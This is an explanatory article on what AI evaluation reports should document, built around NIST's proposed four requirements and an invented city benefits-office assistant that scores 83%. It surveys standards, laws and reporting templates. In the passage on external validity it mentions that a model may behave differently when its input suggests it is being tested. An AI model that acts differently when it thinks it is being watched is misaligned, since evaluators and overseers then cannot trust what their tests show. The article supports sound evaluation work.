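# What an AI Evaluation Report Should Document: Objectives, Measurement Definitions, Procedures and the Durability of Results

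## What is an AI evaluation report, and what must it explain to be trusted?

An AI evaluation report presents the purpose, methods, results and limits of an evaluation of an AI system to people who did not carry it out. It may be a long technical document that a company publishes with a new model, or a few pages that an official attaches to a purchasing decision. Most readers cannot repeat the evaluation because they lack access to the system, the questions or the answers, so their trust in the results has to rest on what the evaluators wrote down.

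In July 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an outline for a future international standard on AI testing. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) proposes a short list of what evaluators should document: how they set their objectives, how they defined and measured what they were looking for, whether they followed proper procedures, and how well the results will remain valid as time passes and conditions change. NIST had not published the full draft by the end of July 2026.

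### Who writes these reports, and who relies on them

The companies that build AI models write the best-known reports, usually called "system cards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests that the company ran before release and links them to its decision about safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on two other models.

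Outside evaluators often contribute to developers' reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites testing by METR, an independent research organisation, to support the company's judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by Apollo Research, which is also independent, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Government institutes also publish evaluations themselves. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI) lists a joint British and American assessment of the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3.

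Deployers are the organisations that put a system to use, often without having built the model inside it. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists them as evaluators alongside developers and third parties. But according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation capability of their own and rely on ready-made tools, which rarely address the questions they care about most.

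The readers are just as mixed. NIST names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the technical staff who fit a system into existing software. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for evaluators from the Canadian government department ISED, adds regulators, policymakers and individual consumers. Their decisions also differ: whether to release a model and with which safeguards, whether to buy it, whether to expose the public to it, and whether to send it back for redesign.

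A report that serves one of these decisions can be nearly useless for another. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes evaluations that check a developer's claim from evaluations against criteria independent of the developer. Checking a claim suits a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law offers remedies when the claim is false. An evaluation against independent criteria can cover broader topics, such as discrimination or governance, but the reader then needs to know whose criteria they were and why the evaluators chose them.

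In an invented example, a city benefits office tests an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing support. The assistant is built on a language model (a program that generates text). Staff sample 400 questions from last year's enquiries, 300 routine and 100 complex, and put them to the assistant. A language model acting as grader passes 270 of the routine answers and 62 of the complex ones. The overall pass rate is 332 out of 400, or 83%, which is the figure the office's managers will remember.

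### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

NIST groups the ways of checking an AI system under the abbreviation TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. People in the field use these words inconsistently, and much of the outline is an attempt to clarify their meanings.

Evaluation, the umbrella term, means using a clear and documented method to determine whether, or how far, a target meets a set of characteristics or criteria. For example, an organisation evaluates software vendors when it compares them to find the best one for its needs.

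Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks a system against its specification, as when a software provider confirms that the AI system it developed matches what the client ordered. Validation checks a system against its intended use, as when an organisation buying an AI system confirms that the system meets its business needs. An assistant could meet all its contract's requirements, including those for speed, languages and answer length, and still be no help to someone facing eviction. NIST notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model, who has never seen the city's housing rules, is therefore poorly placed to validate it for the benefits office, however thorough the system card.

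In this scheme, testing is a method of determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. NIST's example is scoring an AI system on how many inputs from a specified dataset it answers with the canonical, or expected, response. Other methods include interviews with users. The office's 400 questions are therefore a test, which the office is using for validation. The office can run the test flawlessly and still fall short on validation if the questions or the grading do not match what residents need.

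These definitions are provisional. NIST again invited comment on what the four words mean with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments. Until the definitions are settled, an author who writes that a system "has been validated" would do well to state which needs it was validated against and whose needs they were.

### The vocabulary of measurement

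Five more terms come from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades trying to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

A construct is the concept that an evaluation is meant to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this definition, with a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions as an example. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. For the benefits office, the construct is the accuracy of advice.

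Operationalization turns the construct into something observable, with rules for observing and scoring it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this down for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. The construct, called the phenomenon in the paper, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the right one. In the office's case, the task is to answer 400 past enquiries, and the metric is the share of answers that the grader passes.

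A score can easily fail to reflect the concept it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) recommends settling what the concept means before building the instrument, partly because people without technical training can help decide the meaning. For example, a housing adviser may have firm views on whether an answer is accurate if everything in it is true but it leaves out a deadline. The adviser has little chance to object if "accurate" is defined only in the grader's instructions.

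Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct. When it is low, Bean and colleagues write, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common causes of low validity. The first is that a measure can cover only part of the construct. In an example from NIST, an organisation sets out to evaluate a system's security but examines only the model, so it misses the surrounding infrastructure and does not measure the system's security. The second is that scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as fluent or lengthy prose. The office would have this problem if its grader favoured confident, well-formatted answers.

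External validity is the degree to which results hold outside the test conditions. It depends as much on the choice of questions as on the scoring. Wallach and colleagues stress that the population from which evaluators draw their data, and the way they sample it, determine whether the measurements generalise and to what. Last year's enquiries are real, but a written question doesn't capture a live conversation, in which a resident may ask a follow-up, leave out the crucial fact or bring two problems at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test. Such cues are unlikely to turn up in ordinary use.

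Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. NIST's outline lists the term among those its standard will define, but does not define it yet. The closest it comes is a call for processes that are "repeatable such that they can consistently yield reliable results". NIST notes that evaluators who reduce a rich concept to a simpler one may gain reliability but lose validity. For example, if the office's grader checked only whether each answer named the correct form, it could give identical marks on every run without measuring most of what makes advice accurate.

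### The four things to explain

Much evaluation work exists to build trust or to supply evidence, and NIST derives its documentation requirements from that purpose.

It calls for documentation of how the engagement, meaning the whole evaluation from agreeing its purpose to delivering its report, is based on "appropriately defined and measurable objectives". The evaluators should have set these objectives in a repeatable way and "with suitable input from interested parties", the people and organisations that rely on the system or the report or are affected by either. The benefits office would have to explain who chose to test accuracy ahead of, say, whether the assistant passes difficult cases to a human. It would also have to name the tenants or caseworkers it consulted, or admit that it consulted none.

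The documentation should show how characteristics, data points and measures "have been appropriately defined, operationalized, and measured". The office's readers need to know what makes an enquiry "complex" and what an answer must contain to pass. They also need a reason to trust the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and ISED wants evaluators to disclose to what extent humans audited the automated scores.

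NIST also asks the report to explain how the engagement "followed appropriate procedures throughout". The word "throughout" matters most, because a careful sampling plan is worth less if staff rewrote the assistant's instructions after seeing the first batch of failures, or reran the questions it got wrong. Only a record of the whole process would reveal either.

Finally, evaluators should explain how the applicability of the results "can be expected to change over time" and under shifts in the environment. Unlike the other explanations, which are records, this one is a forecast. The office knows that the city may revise its eligibility rules and that the supplier may replace the underlying model, so it can state in advance how either change would affect the 83%.

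Each requirement begins with "how", so an evaluation team cannot meet it merely by stating that it followed good practice. But three of the four use some form of the word "appropriate", and NIST sets no threshold for it. NIST explains that evaluation methods are changing too fast for detailed prescriptions. That is reasonable, but it means a thin report could claim to comply, so the requirements are more useful as questions for readers to ask than as a standard for passing or failing a report.

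NIST also asks for methodology sections on AI to be more detailed than in other fields, with more discussion of "choices and rationale", so that different readers interpret the report in the same way. In practice, this may be the more useful demand. Readers should learn what the evaluators could and could not measure; how accurate, general and uncertain the results are; which features of the context affected them; and why the evaluators made certain choices, such as prioritizing one objective over another. The office probably could not measure whether residents who followed the advice went on to receive the support they were due. It had some reason, perhaps cost, for using a language model as grader instead of its own caseworkers. If the report omits that reason, readers cannot tell whether the office was saving money or had overlooked the alternative.

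### Why AI needs the longer explanation

NIST's first reason is complexity. Engineers usually manage a complicated system by checking its parts and then how they fit together, but this is hard to do with large AI models. Their internal workings are hard to analyse, their training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review, and their unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to reason about anything built on them. People add to the complexity, because a system that does well in one evaluation may do worse when its users treat it differently.

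Knowledge of the system is also scattered. The developer understands the model but may not know how a reseller or a city office will use it, while the office knows its residents and rules but lacks the developer's technical insight. A report is one of the few places where both kinds of knowledge can be combined. The number of situations worth testing also grows much faster than any budget, so evaluators always leave most of them out, and readers need to know which ones.

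Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally out of reach for large models, so evaluators report tendencies and likelihoods instead. A manager used to fire certificates may read 83% as a fixed property of the assistant. NIST considers it especially important to set expectations when results pass to another party.

The results of any evaluation can also go out of date, but NIST thinks the problem is more pronounced for AI, because changes in the world can undermine the statistics a model relies on and because some systems keep changing after release. These problems would matter less if evaluators already reported their work well, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes agreement that reporting is a weak point of current practice.

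### What a reader cannot conclude from "83%"

The figure combines two quite different results. The assistant passed on 90% of routine questions (270 of 300) and 62% of complex ones (62 of 100). Complex questions make up a quarter of the test but more than half of the failures (38 of 68). A manager who wants the assistant to handle routine enquiries and leave the rest to staff should look at the 90%, while one who plans to let it answer everything should worry about the 62%.

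The average also depends on the mix of enquiries. With the same pass rates, the assistant would score 76% overall if half of the enquiries it received were complex, and about 87% if only one in ten were. A reader can't tell from the 83% figure whether the three-to-one split matches last year's enquiries or whether staff chose it to have enough complex cases to examine.

The 83% is the share of answers that the grader passed, which may differ from the share that were correct. If a caseworker reviewed the 332 passes and rejected 20, the score would fall to 78%. The caseworker might also accept some of the 68 failures, which would raise it again. Even with perfect grading, a simple count gives a missing phone number the same weight as a wrong deadline, though only the wrong deadline is likely to make somebody lose a claim.

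A score of 83% is hard to judge without a comparison. If the office's own staff scored 75% on the same questions, the case for the assistant would be much stronger than if they scored 95%. This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends baselines, such as human performance, when the aim is to compare AI with the alternative. A different sample of 400 questions would also have produced a somewhat different score, and a second run on the same questions might have too.

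The reader also does not know exactly which system scored 83%. ISED asks evaluators to report the version of the model or system, its settings and the instructions it received, so that others can judge how the result relates to their own use. If the supplier has since updated the model, the score describes an assistant that residents can no longer use. The questions are also from last year, so if the city has changed its housing rules since then, an answer that passed the test could now send a resident to apply for support that no longer exists.

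## Which standards and laws say what an evaluation report must contain?

None of the laws described below would require the benefits office to explain its 83%. The few binding rules on evaluation reports are recent and apply only to companies that build the most powerful models. Everyone else works from voluntary guidance, much of it still in draft.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), explains the terms used in standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A "shall" in a voluntary standard creates no legal duty, but anyone who claims to conform to the standard must meet it for the claim to be valid. If a city writes the standard into a purchasing contract, the contract also binds the supplier to it.

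### NIST's drafts

The four requirements come from NIST's *Outline* (2025). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the release date as 29 July 2025. NIST intends the eventual standard to apply to all sectors and types of AI system. The requirements appear in the clause on terms and concepts, where NIST writes that documentation "should clarify" them. If the final standard keeps "should", all four will be recommendations in ISO's sense, so a report could omit them and still conform.

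The outline has to go through several more stages before it can become an international standard. NIST took comments on it until 12 September 2025 and planned to turn it into a full text, a "zero draft", with further rounds of comment. NIST will then submit the draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. SC 42 is the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards that apply across sectors. INCITS/AI has to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 has to accept it. The members then negotiate the text by consensus, and NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

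NIST started the zero drafts project partly to speed up standard-setting. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz described the agency as still working to turn its outlines into concrete text. When NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, only a companion standard on documentation had reached a first full draft.

That companion, NIST AI 300-1, is the draft by Amironesei and Dunietz. It provides templates for public documents about datasets and models, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026. The model template has eight main fields. Only the field that identifies the model is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six are optional, including the evaluation field, which holds evidence of the model's "quality and fitness for use".

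A developer could therefore meet the template's requirements without publishing any evaluation results, but any results it does publish must go in the evaluation field. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the template has to suit all contexts, so they leave stricter demands to "profiles", add-on documents that anyone can write for a sector, a region or a level of risk. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but cannot relax a required one. The draft comes with a default profile with more detailed fields and more requirements. A group of cities could write another that requires evaluation evidence for every model they buy.

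Such a profile would still cover only part of what the benefits office tested. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, excluding output filters and the rest of the finished system. The office's assistant also has instructions and perhaps a copy of the city's housing rules, and the 83% measures all of these working together. NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature and has left it to future work.

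NIST AI 800-2 is closer to what an evaluator needs. NIST released this draft on 30 January 2026 for technical staff who run automated benchmark tests, in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices in order: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks; designing, running and debugging the test; and analyzing the results statistically, sharing details and data, and qualifying the claims made from the results.

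The Princeton researchers liked this structure but thought the draft focused too much on capability. They had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. They therefore want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective and to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Two assistants could both score 83%, one by failing the same questions every time and the other by failing different ones on each run. The office could send questions on the first assistant's weak topics to staff, but it could not do this for the second.

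Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the initial draft in July. NIST has also opened two more drafts for comment. One is the TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2), which was open until 6 October 2026. NIST announced the other on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It concerns uplift, meaning how far AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

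### Guidance from governments and researchers

Unlike NIST, the international network has issued finished guidance. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. The network's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, gives fuller guidance for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model. It places no legal duty on them.

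The network drew heavily on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for detail on most topics. NIST said that the February consensus reflected many of its own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence of a settled international view than ten signatures might suggest.

The guidance is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers automated tests that already exist, and the network excludes building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards and studying uplift. The benefits office made its own test from last year's enquiries, so it could use the advice on grading and record-keeping, but the guidance would not help it choose the 400 questions or explain to a manager what 83% means.

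ISED's post on what evaluators should share, part of a series by members of the network, covers more kinds of evaluation. ISED asks evaluators to share at least five things: the intent of the evaluation, the methodology, the exact model or system, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. NIST's four requirements don't include conflicts of interest, although a reader would surely want to know if the assistant's supplier had paid for the test. ISED wants evaluators to match how much they disclose to the system's risk and potential impact. It expects more use of report templates but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. The post is advice and has no legal force.

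Researchers have also proposed reporting forms. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed *STREAM*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It includes a three-page template. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) provides a questionnaire on who made an evaluation and when, what it covers, how it works, and what evidence there is that it is valid and reliable.

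Two other proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (2025), by Dhar and colleagues, proposes a short disclosure card to accompany published results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, combines a reporting format with a tool for tracking how completely results are documented. These forms are all voluntary, although a journal, buyer or regulator could adopt one.

### Laws and signed promises

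The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and document the work. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

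The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same duty but must show compliance another way, so the Code carries more weight than ordinary guidance.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the evaluators set out to test, not a fault in the set-up. Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report justifying that decision. The developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and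 state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The developer must also update the Model Report if something materially undermines the justification. The Code's examples include a change in the model's capabilities and developments that weaken the external validity of earlier evaluations. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These reports go to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

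California's law requires less detail but makes more of it public. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its full set of duties applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

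SB 53 also requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework, explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards, and comply with it. The law does not prescribe how to measure anything, but if a company wrote a NIST or ISO practice into its framework, California could enforce that commitment. For the largest developers, this may be the most direct way for a voluntary standard to become a legal duty.

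The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. That rule on test procedures was stricter than anything in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

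The newest commitments are political promises made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes them as voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. The announced deadlines don't cover what an auditor's report must contain or who may read it.

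Even less is public about a separate federal framework for voluntary AI testing. The administration declined to produce key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In September, the administration had reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

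### Older rules for test reports

Laboratories and software testers settled many of these questions long before language models existed. ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories of every kind. A report under the standard must identify the item tested, the method, the dates of the work and the person who authorised the report. It must also record any departure from the method and state that the results relate only to the items tested. The standard is voluntary, but accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it, and a laboratory that fails can lose business that depends on accreditation.

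The rule about items tested would greatly help the benefits office's readers, because it would tie the 83% to one version of the assistant. ISO/IEC 17025 is much less helpful for judging how long a result will hold. A calibration laboratory may not recommend a date for the next calibration on its certificate unless the customer has agreed. This is somewhat reasonable, since the laboratory doesn't know how heavily the customer will use the instrument. An outside evaluator who has never seen the office's enquiries is in a similar position.

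ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, revised in 2021, provides templates for software test documents. Its test completion report summarises the testing, records departures from the plan and lists the remaining risks. The standard assumes that testers can usually say in advance what a correct result looks like, which is harder when an AI assistant can answer well in many ways.

ISO and IEC are adapting this tradition to AI in a series numbered 42119. In 2025 they published one part, an overview of testing AI systems, as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. At the end of that year, parts on verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and text-generating systems were still in development, so ISO is likely to complete its rules for AI evaluation reports in stages. NIST wants its own framework to fit alongside such standards.

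### Is durability the least covered requirement?

The table compares nine of these instruments with NIST's four requirements. "Yes" means the instrument covers the substance of the requirement, and "part" means it covers only some of it. The marks for AI 800-2 are based on the practices that Princeton University describes. The table leaves out the researchers' templates, which have no official standing; the 42119 series, which is incomplete; and the Accord, whose standards are still to come. New York's amended act would probably get the same marks as California's.

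| Instrument | Force | Objectives, and whose input | Definitions and measurement | Procedures | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST testing outline | Voluntary, outline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST AI 300-1, model template | Voluntary, draft | No | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| International network's best practice | Voluntary | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
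| Canadian guidance | Voluntary | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary means of meeting a legal duty | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Law | No | Part | Part | Part |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary, needed for accreditation | No | Part | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3 | Voluntary | Part | Part | Yes | No |

Durability is the requirement most often missing entirely, with four marked "no". Some of the part marks are also generous. ISED asks when a dataset was created and whether any correct answers change over time, such as the name of Canada's prime minister, but it doesn't ask evaluators to say when their results will stop applying. SB 53 gets a part mark because it requires a new report when a model is substantially modified, but it doesn't require one when the world around the model changes.

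The EU Code is the exception because it requires developers to state in advance what would overturn their conclusions. This is probably because the AI Office supervises models for as long as they are on the market, whereas most guidance treats an evaluation as finished once the report is written. The Code's rule applies to the overall judgement that a model's risks are acceptable, so readers may not learn from it how long any single score remains useful.

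Only NIST's outline earns a full yes in the objectives column. Most of the evaluation guidance calls for a statement of purpose, but hardly any of it calls for a record of who helped to choose that purpose. Amironesei and Dunietz come close when they write that explaining what input an organisation received from the audience for its documentation, and what it did about it, "can" increase trust. In ISO's vocabulary, however, "can" marks a statement of fact, not a recommendation. The Code has developers report whether outsiders influenced the decision to proceed with a model, but that decision comes after the choice of what to test. If NIST's first requirement were split in two, the half about interested parties would be covered even less well than durability.

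The benefits office could state briefly near the front of its report that staff used the international network's advice on grading and record-keeping, that they wrote the test questions themselves without a standard to follow, and that the office does not claim conformity with any standard. It could add that the report is organised around NIST's four requirements, which are still a proposal.

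## How should a report state its objectives and who helped to set them?

A report should begin by stating the decision that the evaluation is meant to inform. The benefits office might be deciding whether to let its assistant answer routine enquiries without a caseworker checking each reply, or whether to renew the supplier's contract. The same 400 questions are relevant to both decisions, but the office could have good reason to renew the contract even if a caseworker still needs to check the assistant's replies.

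### Purpose and technical objectives

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, separates an evaluation's purpose from its technical objectives. The purpose is the question somebody needs to answer. The technical objectives are the exact system under test, the metric, the score that counts as success and the uncertainty the evaluators will tolerate, such as a maximum width for a confidence interval or a limit on how much scores may vary between repeated trials.

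One of their examples is a choice between two face recognition systems. The purpose is to find out whether a new technique performs significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse, or about the same. The technical objectives list five metrics, including sensitivity (the share of true matches that a system finds) and specificity (the share of non-matches that it rejects). They also cover the groups to compare (by race, gender and age) and the conditions to vary, such as lighting and movement.

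This evaluation succeeds if it settles which system is better, even if the new one performs worse. Report writers easily confuse the success of the evaluation with the success of the system. The office's test would succeed, for example, if it showed clearly that the assistant can't handle complex enquiries.

Carro and colleagues argue that many evaluators start with what to measure and never state why, which may bias the whole process. They don't measure how large this bias is, but it could arise without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the office's managers had told staff only to "see how well the assistant works". Staff would probably take whichever enquiries were easiest to find, and they would have no particular reason to separate routine questions from complex ones. They would then need a way to mark the answers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and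 Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Once the 83% came in, a manager who wanted to launch could say that the target had always been 80%, and a sceptical colleague could say it had been 90%.

The network also gives an example where the right metric depends on the client. A company using AI to screen job applicants might prioritise recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision, to filter out weak ones. Suppose 30 of 200 applicants are strong. One tool shortlists 45 people, including 27 of the strong candidates, so its recall is 90% (27 of 30) and its precision is 60% (27 of 45). A stricter tool shortlists 20 people, 18 of them strong, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 90%. The F-score, a common measure that combines recall and precision, is 72% for both tools.

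A hospital that badly needs nurses would want the first tool, while a small firm with only one manager free to interview might want the stricter one. Neither client can choose if the evaluators report only the F-score, and reporting only precision in effect makes the choice for both. The choice also affects applicants, since the stricter tool turns away 12 strong candidates and the other turns away three. Most of that harm falls on people other than the clients, which is a good reason to ask somebody besides the client what the evaluation should measure.

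### What NIST's wording requires

NIST asks evaluators to set measurable objectives and to set them in a "functional, appropriate, and repeatable manner". The outline doesn't explain these adjectives, so what follows is one reasonable reading.

An objective is measurable if a reader can tell from the results whether the system met it. "Passes at least 85% of routine questions" is measurable in this sense, but "helpful to residents" is not. An objective can be measurable without an automated test. For example, NIST suggests that evaluators could leave a concept such as user satisfaction abstract and ask users about it in a survey, though this may cost more and give less precise results. NIST also accepts that evaluation may never fully settle some heavily debated matters, including some questions about ethical behaviour. The report should name any such objective that the evaluators dropped,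 or readers may assume that nobody raised it.

A functional process produces objectives that an evaluation team can use, so a workshop that ends with forty unranked worries isn't functional. An appropriate process fits the stakes. Half an hour with two colleagues may be enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but not for one that tells people facing eviction their deadlines. A process is repeatable if another team could follow the same steps with the same kinds of people. The second team might still reach different objectives because people's needs change, which is why NIST plans guidance on continually checking and updating objectives.

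The phrase "suitable input from interested parties" is the vaguest part, because NIST doesn't specify how many people to ask or whether their answers have to change anything.

### What programme evaluators already require

People who evaluate schools, health campaigns and welfare programmes have had written rules on this for decades. The Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation, a coalition of North American professional associations, published its first standards in 1981. The third edition of its Program Evaluation Standards (2011) says that evaluators should attend to everyone with a stake in a programme or its evaluation. They should negotiate the evaluation's purposes with them, return to those purposes as needs change, and document what was agreed.

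The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took a similar approach in its 1999 framework for evaluating public health programmes. Engaging stakeholders was the first of six steps, before describing the programme or choosing a design. The stakeholders were the people who run a programme, the people it serves or affects, and the people who will use the findings. For the benefits office, these would be the supplier and caseworkers, the residents, and the managers.

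These standards are also voluntary, but they are more specific than NIST's phrase. They call for stakeholder input before the evaluation is designed, including input on its purpose, and for a written record of that input. A 2009 review in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, covering two decades of research, concluded that engagement between evaluators and stakeholders makes people more likely to use an evaluation's findings. People can use wrong findings, so the review's conclusion is not evidence that consultation makes the measurements more accurate.

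The practice is easier to apply to some AI evaluations than to others. A programme evaluator or a city office can usually find out whom a programme serves. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of people, because its customers may use the model for almost anything. It would have to pick a few important uses, consult people involved in them, and state which uses it left out.

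### Gathering the input

Evaluators first work out whom to ask. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, list six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and impacted communities (which include advocates and representatives). Evaluators then find a named person for each role. One person may fill several roles, and residents who use the assistant are both end-users and an impacted community. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* adds people who could be "empowered or disadvantaged" by how evaluators set the criteria. For the office, this could include a local tenants' advice group, whose volunteers would have to help anyone the assistant misled.

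*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* allows evaluators to use a language model to summarise policies and logs, suggest topics, and even stand in for people when direct contact is difficult. But it treats these methods as a complement to human input, because informal workarounds and time pressure usually emerge only in conversation. An evaluator who asked a language model to play a resident should say so in the report and should not count it as a consultation.

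Questions for the people a system affects need some care. Kim and colleagues interviewed staff for one to two hours each about every stage of a system's life, from the original problem to monitoring. One user of a housing allocation tool doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. A resident probably has no view on confidence intervals but may well remember wrong advice that cost them a month's rent.

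In workshops, people can react to one another and to real examples. For instance, the office could show residents ten of the assistant's answers and ask which ones they would complain about. Surveys reach more people and show how common a concern is, but they mostly cover concerns the evaluators already know about, so it makes sense to run them after the interviews.

The evaluators then have to turn remarks into objectives. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* illustrates this with a rail company that wants to use AI in hiring. A manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes the construct "productivity", and a worry about shifting liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability". Each construct then needs an observable indicator.

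The parties will usually have more objectives than the budget can cover, so they have to rank them. A simple method is to give everyone ten points to distribute among the objectives. The evaluators should keep the totals for each group separate, since otherwise twelve residents will outvote six caseworkers. Some objectives shouldn't be ranked by points. If a wrong deadline can cause somebody to lose their home, the evaluators can make accuracy on deadlines a minimum requirement that good performance elsewhere can't offset.

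Minimum requirements can also settle conflicts. The hospital and the small firm could agree to require a recall of at least 85%, then prefer the tool with the highest precision among those that qualify. If no compromise works, evaluators can report both measures and let readers choose, or a named person can decide and the report can record who disagreed. Blending the conflicting objectives into one score is the worst option because it hides the disagreement from the people who must act on the result.

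Carro and colleagues recommend agreeing on a primary objective with the stakeholders and circulating the draft plan for comment. The team can then pre-register the objectives to show that it set them before it had results.

### What to record

The report should state whom the evaluators consulted, by role and number, how they chose these people, and which invitees did not come. It should also state what each group asked for, which requests the evaluators adopted or refused, and why. The report can usually give roles without names, since a caseworker may speak less freely if the director can find their name in an appendix.

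*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* calls its version of this record a Context Brief. The brief covers the parties, the likely uses, the constraints, the decisions ahead and the main uncertainties. It also distinguishes between evidence that evaluators can get from the model's outputs and evidence that requires watching the system in use. For example, the office can test the accuracy of advice with 400 written questions, but to find out whether residents act on that advice, it must track what some of them do.

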